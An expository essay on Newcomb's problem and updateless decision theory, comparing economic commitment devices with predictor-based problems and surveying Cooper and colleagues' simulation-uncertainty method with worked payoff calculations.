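Philosophers disagree about whether Newcomb problems occur in real life. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, Spencer says that realistic ones might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoners' dilemmas. Another review of the collection, also called *Newcomb's Problem*, says that contributor José Luis Bermúdez takes up the view that they never occur. The reviewer finds this surprising, since going to vote gives a person evidence that similar people are voting too. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed's own book accepts only versions of the prisoners' dilemma as realistic cases.

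The same post describes a Newcomb problem that needs no superhuman predictor. You take a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes, and then choose whether to take only an opaque box or also a transparent box holding $10. All the money goes to charity. The experimenter says that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the opaque box now holds $1,000 if you took only one box then. Yesterday's choice serves as the prediction, and the two choices are alike for the same reason as the absent-minded driver's.

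### Commitments and predictions

In economics, a commitment is something a person does beforehand. The chain store signs a contract, the government appoints a strict central banker, and the machine maker promises to buy its machines back. The act usually requires a sacrifice or closes off an option. Others see it or can infer it, and they behave differently as a result. A causal theorist can readily recommend such an act because it causes its benefits.

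In Newcomb's problem, the person does nothing before the predictor moves. The predictor responds to a forecast of the choice, and the choice itself comes too late to cause anything but the loss of $1,000. The table compares what others respond to in four cases:

| | What the other party responds to | Cost of keeping to the plan at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain store with a contract to fight | A contract the rival knows about | None, because the rival stays out |
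| Government bound to zero inflation | A law that wage setters know about | Giving up a fall in its loss from 2 to 1 |
| Newcomb's problem | A forecast of the choice | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | A forecast of the choice on tails | $100 |

Economists and updateless theorists also ask different questions. Kydland and Prescott asked what a government without commitment will do, and they proposed changing the rules it works under. An updateless theorist asks what the government should do even if nobody changes the rules. Both answers can be right, because governments do not always do what they should.

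But an updateless government would not automatically solve the inflation problem. If the public expects inflation of 1 from every government that is not legally bound, zero inflation brings a loss of 4.5 and inflation of 1 brings a loss of 2.5, so inflation of 1 is the best policy even when judged in advance. Updateless reasoning removes the temptation to break a promise that people believe, but it gives them no evidence that they should believe it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem supplies that evidence by assumption, whereas in economics it has to come from a law, a record or some other visible sign. Most of the work on commitment would therefore still be necessary if policymakers were updateless.

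### Binding oneself early and taking both boxes

*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* defends the usual economic view, arguing that the puzzle disappears once one specifies when the person is deciding. Beforehand, they should bind themselves to take one box if they can. When the boxes are in front of them and nothing binds them, they should take both. Ordinary expected-utility theory gives both answers, so no new theory is needed. The post compares looking for a theory that never leads to time inconsistency to looking for one in which games never have multiple equilibria.

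Many causal theorists say much the same. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky has a one-boxer ask a two-boxer why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. The two-boxer replies that the predictor rewards people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to acquire one.

This reply separates the disposition that is best to have from the act that is best to perform. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* criticises the assumption that the two match. It calls this assumption the "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology" after Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The best disposition and the best act differ for the chain store in a single town, which earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 by sharing the market and 0 by fighting. Selten excluded the store's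 threat to fight. But if rivals could predict its behaviour, an updateless store would carry out the threat, provided that, when it chose the policy, it thought fewer than 60% of rivals would enter regardless.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes Yudkowsky's rejoinder that a rational person should never "end up envying someone else's mere choices". The predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they reason, so a two-boxer who envies a one-boxer's million could have had it by making the same choice. A causal theorist can answer that the predictor rewarded the one-boxer for a fact that was already true of them yesterday, and that today's choice only revealed it. Neither side is likely to persuade the other this way, because each describes the same correlation in its own theory's terms.

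A better argument for the updateless side is that people cannot bind themselves in advance for situations they have not foreseen, as with the mugger's victim. They could resolve now to do whatever they would have wanted to commit to, and the post on time consistency recommends making such a resolution about Newcomb's problem immediately. A causal theorist who made a general resolution of this kind would behave much like an updateless one from then on. Readers of the post added that someone who designs a decision-making program has to choose its rule in advance, so the designer really does decide from the earlier viewpoint.

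*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but justifies them differently, as something like cooperating with one's past self. This may make them easier to accept, since people often keep promises that leave them worse off without thinking that they really gain by it. However, anyone who agrees with Strotz can also reject them more easily, because they see no obligation to follow yesterday's plan.

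### When the predictor looked

A causal theorist's resolution to take one box helps only if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. If the predictor scanned the person's brain yesterday, a contract to take one box would have been worth signing last week, because it would have affected the scan. But Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who makes the forecast from the person's DNA at birth. Signing the contract at the age of 20 then cannot change what is in the boxes, and it costs the person $1,000 when they arrive. From any viewpoint after birth, a causal theorist's best plan is to take both boxes. Taking one box becomes the best plan only if one imagines the person choosing their own genes before birth.

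For a causal theorist, "ex ante optimal" has no definite meaning until one specifies the time from which policies are evaluated. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the ex ante value of a policy evidentially, as the expected payoff given that the agent has that policy. This agrees with the causal value evaluated from a time early enough for the policy to causally affect every prediction. Similarly, a central bank that takes Woodford's timeless perspective chooses the rule it would have adopted far in the past.

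Cooper and colleagues trace the idea of judging acts from a hypothetical earlier viewpoint to Gauthier in 1989 and Christopher Meacham in 2010. Defenders of standard decision theory often argue that a theory is not at fault if its followers do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. Meacham showed that this defence has surprising consequences for other debates about rational choice, and suggested rejecting it. Meacham's alternative is that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, judged by their initial beliefs. This settles how far back the earlier viewpoint should be, but perhaps no actual person has ever held such initial beliefs.

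### Perhaps you are the prediction

A causal theorist can also reach the ex ante optimal policy without an earlier viewpoint, by being unsure who they are. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the person, then someone who faces the boxes may be the simulation. A simulated person who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one. If the chance of being the simulation is 1/2, taking one box is better by

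1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same reasoning applies to the mugging. On tails, the real person faces the request, and on heads, a simulation does. Someone who gives each possibility probability 1/2, and cares about the real person's money, expects $4,950 from paying.

If the predictor is imperfect, the result depends on which belief rule from the absent-minded driver problem the person uses. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time as one who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random, and on tails, it simulates the person and follows the result. A thirder treats the three points at which they could be choosing as equally likely, so they believe they are the simulation with probability 1/3. Taking one box is then better by about $332,667. Multiplying this by 1.5, the average number of such points, gives $499,000, which is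 the ex ante difference between taking one box ($750,000) and taking both ($251,000). For any accuracy, a causal thirder takes one box exactly when the ex ante calculation favours it, so the break-even accuracy is again 0.5005. A causal halfer gives being the simulation a probability of only 1/4 in the example, and needs an accuracy of about 0.501 to take one box.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method extends. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoners' dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that makes her forget the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

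F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder would assign probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest, at about 2.19, when p is about 0.88. With the beliefs just described, a causal theorist who plans on this p has no reason to change it. The same is true of always defecting, which yields 2.08, and of cooperating with probability 0.36, which yields 1.68 and is the worst policy. A causal theorist using this method can therefore accept the best policy, but the method does not lead them to it.

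Some forms of dependence don't look like the result of a fixed number of simulations, so Cooper and colleagues propose beliefs that weight each predictor or similar agent by how strongly its behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's own policy. They prove that if the dependence is differentiable (has a well-defined slope everywhere), the ex ante optimal policy always passes the causal test under these beliefs. If the dependence is only continuous, simulations can still approximate it more and more closely, and some policies that pass the test in the approximations approach the ex ante optimal ones.

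The method may fail if the dependence can jump. A predictor who fills the box only for people certain to take one box creates a jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problem with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about who one is can reconcile causal theory with the only ex ante optimal policy. To have reasonable beliefs, agents must give some probability to being any exact copy of themselves that might exist, believe that their choice affects what this copy does, and give no probability to being in a situation that cannot arise.

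Even where the method works, the beliefs it requires can be hard to accept. If Dorothea and her twin Theodora wore shoes of different colours, Dorothea would have to think she might be Theodora even though she could see her own shoes. A central bank would have to think it might be a forecast in the mind of a wage setter. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, whatever that thing is made of. Someone who finds this implausible can still follow the ex ante optimal policy, but needs a reason other than its causal effects.
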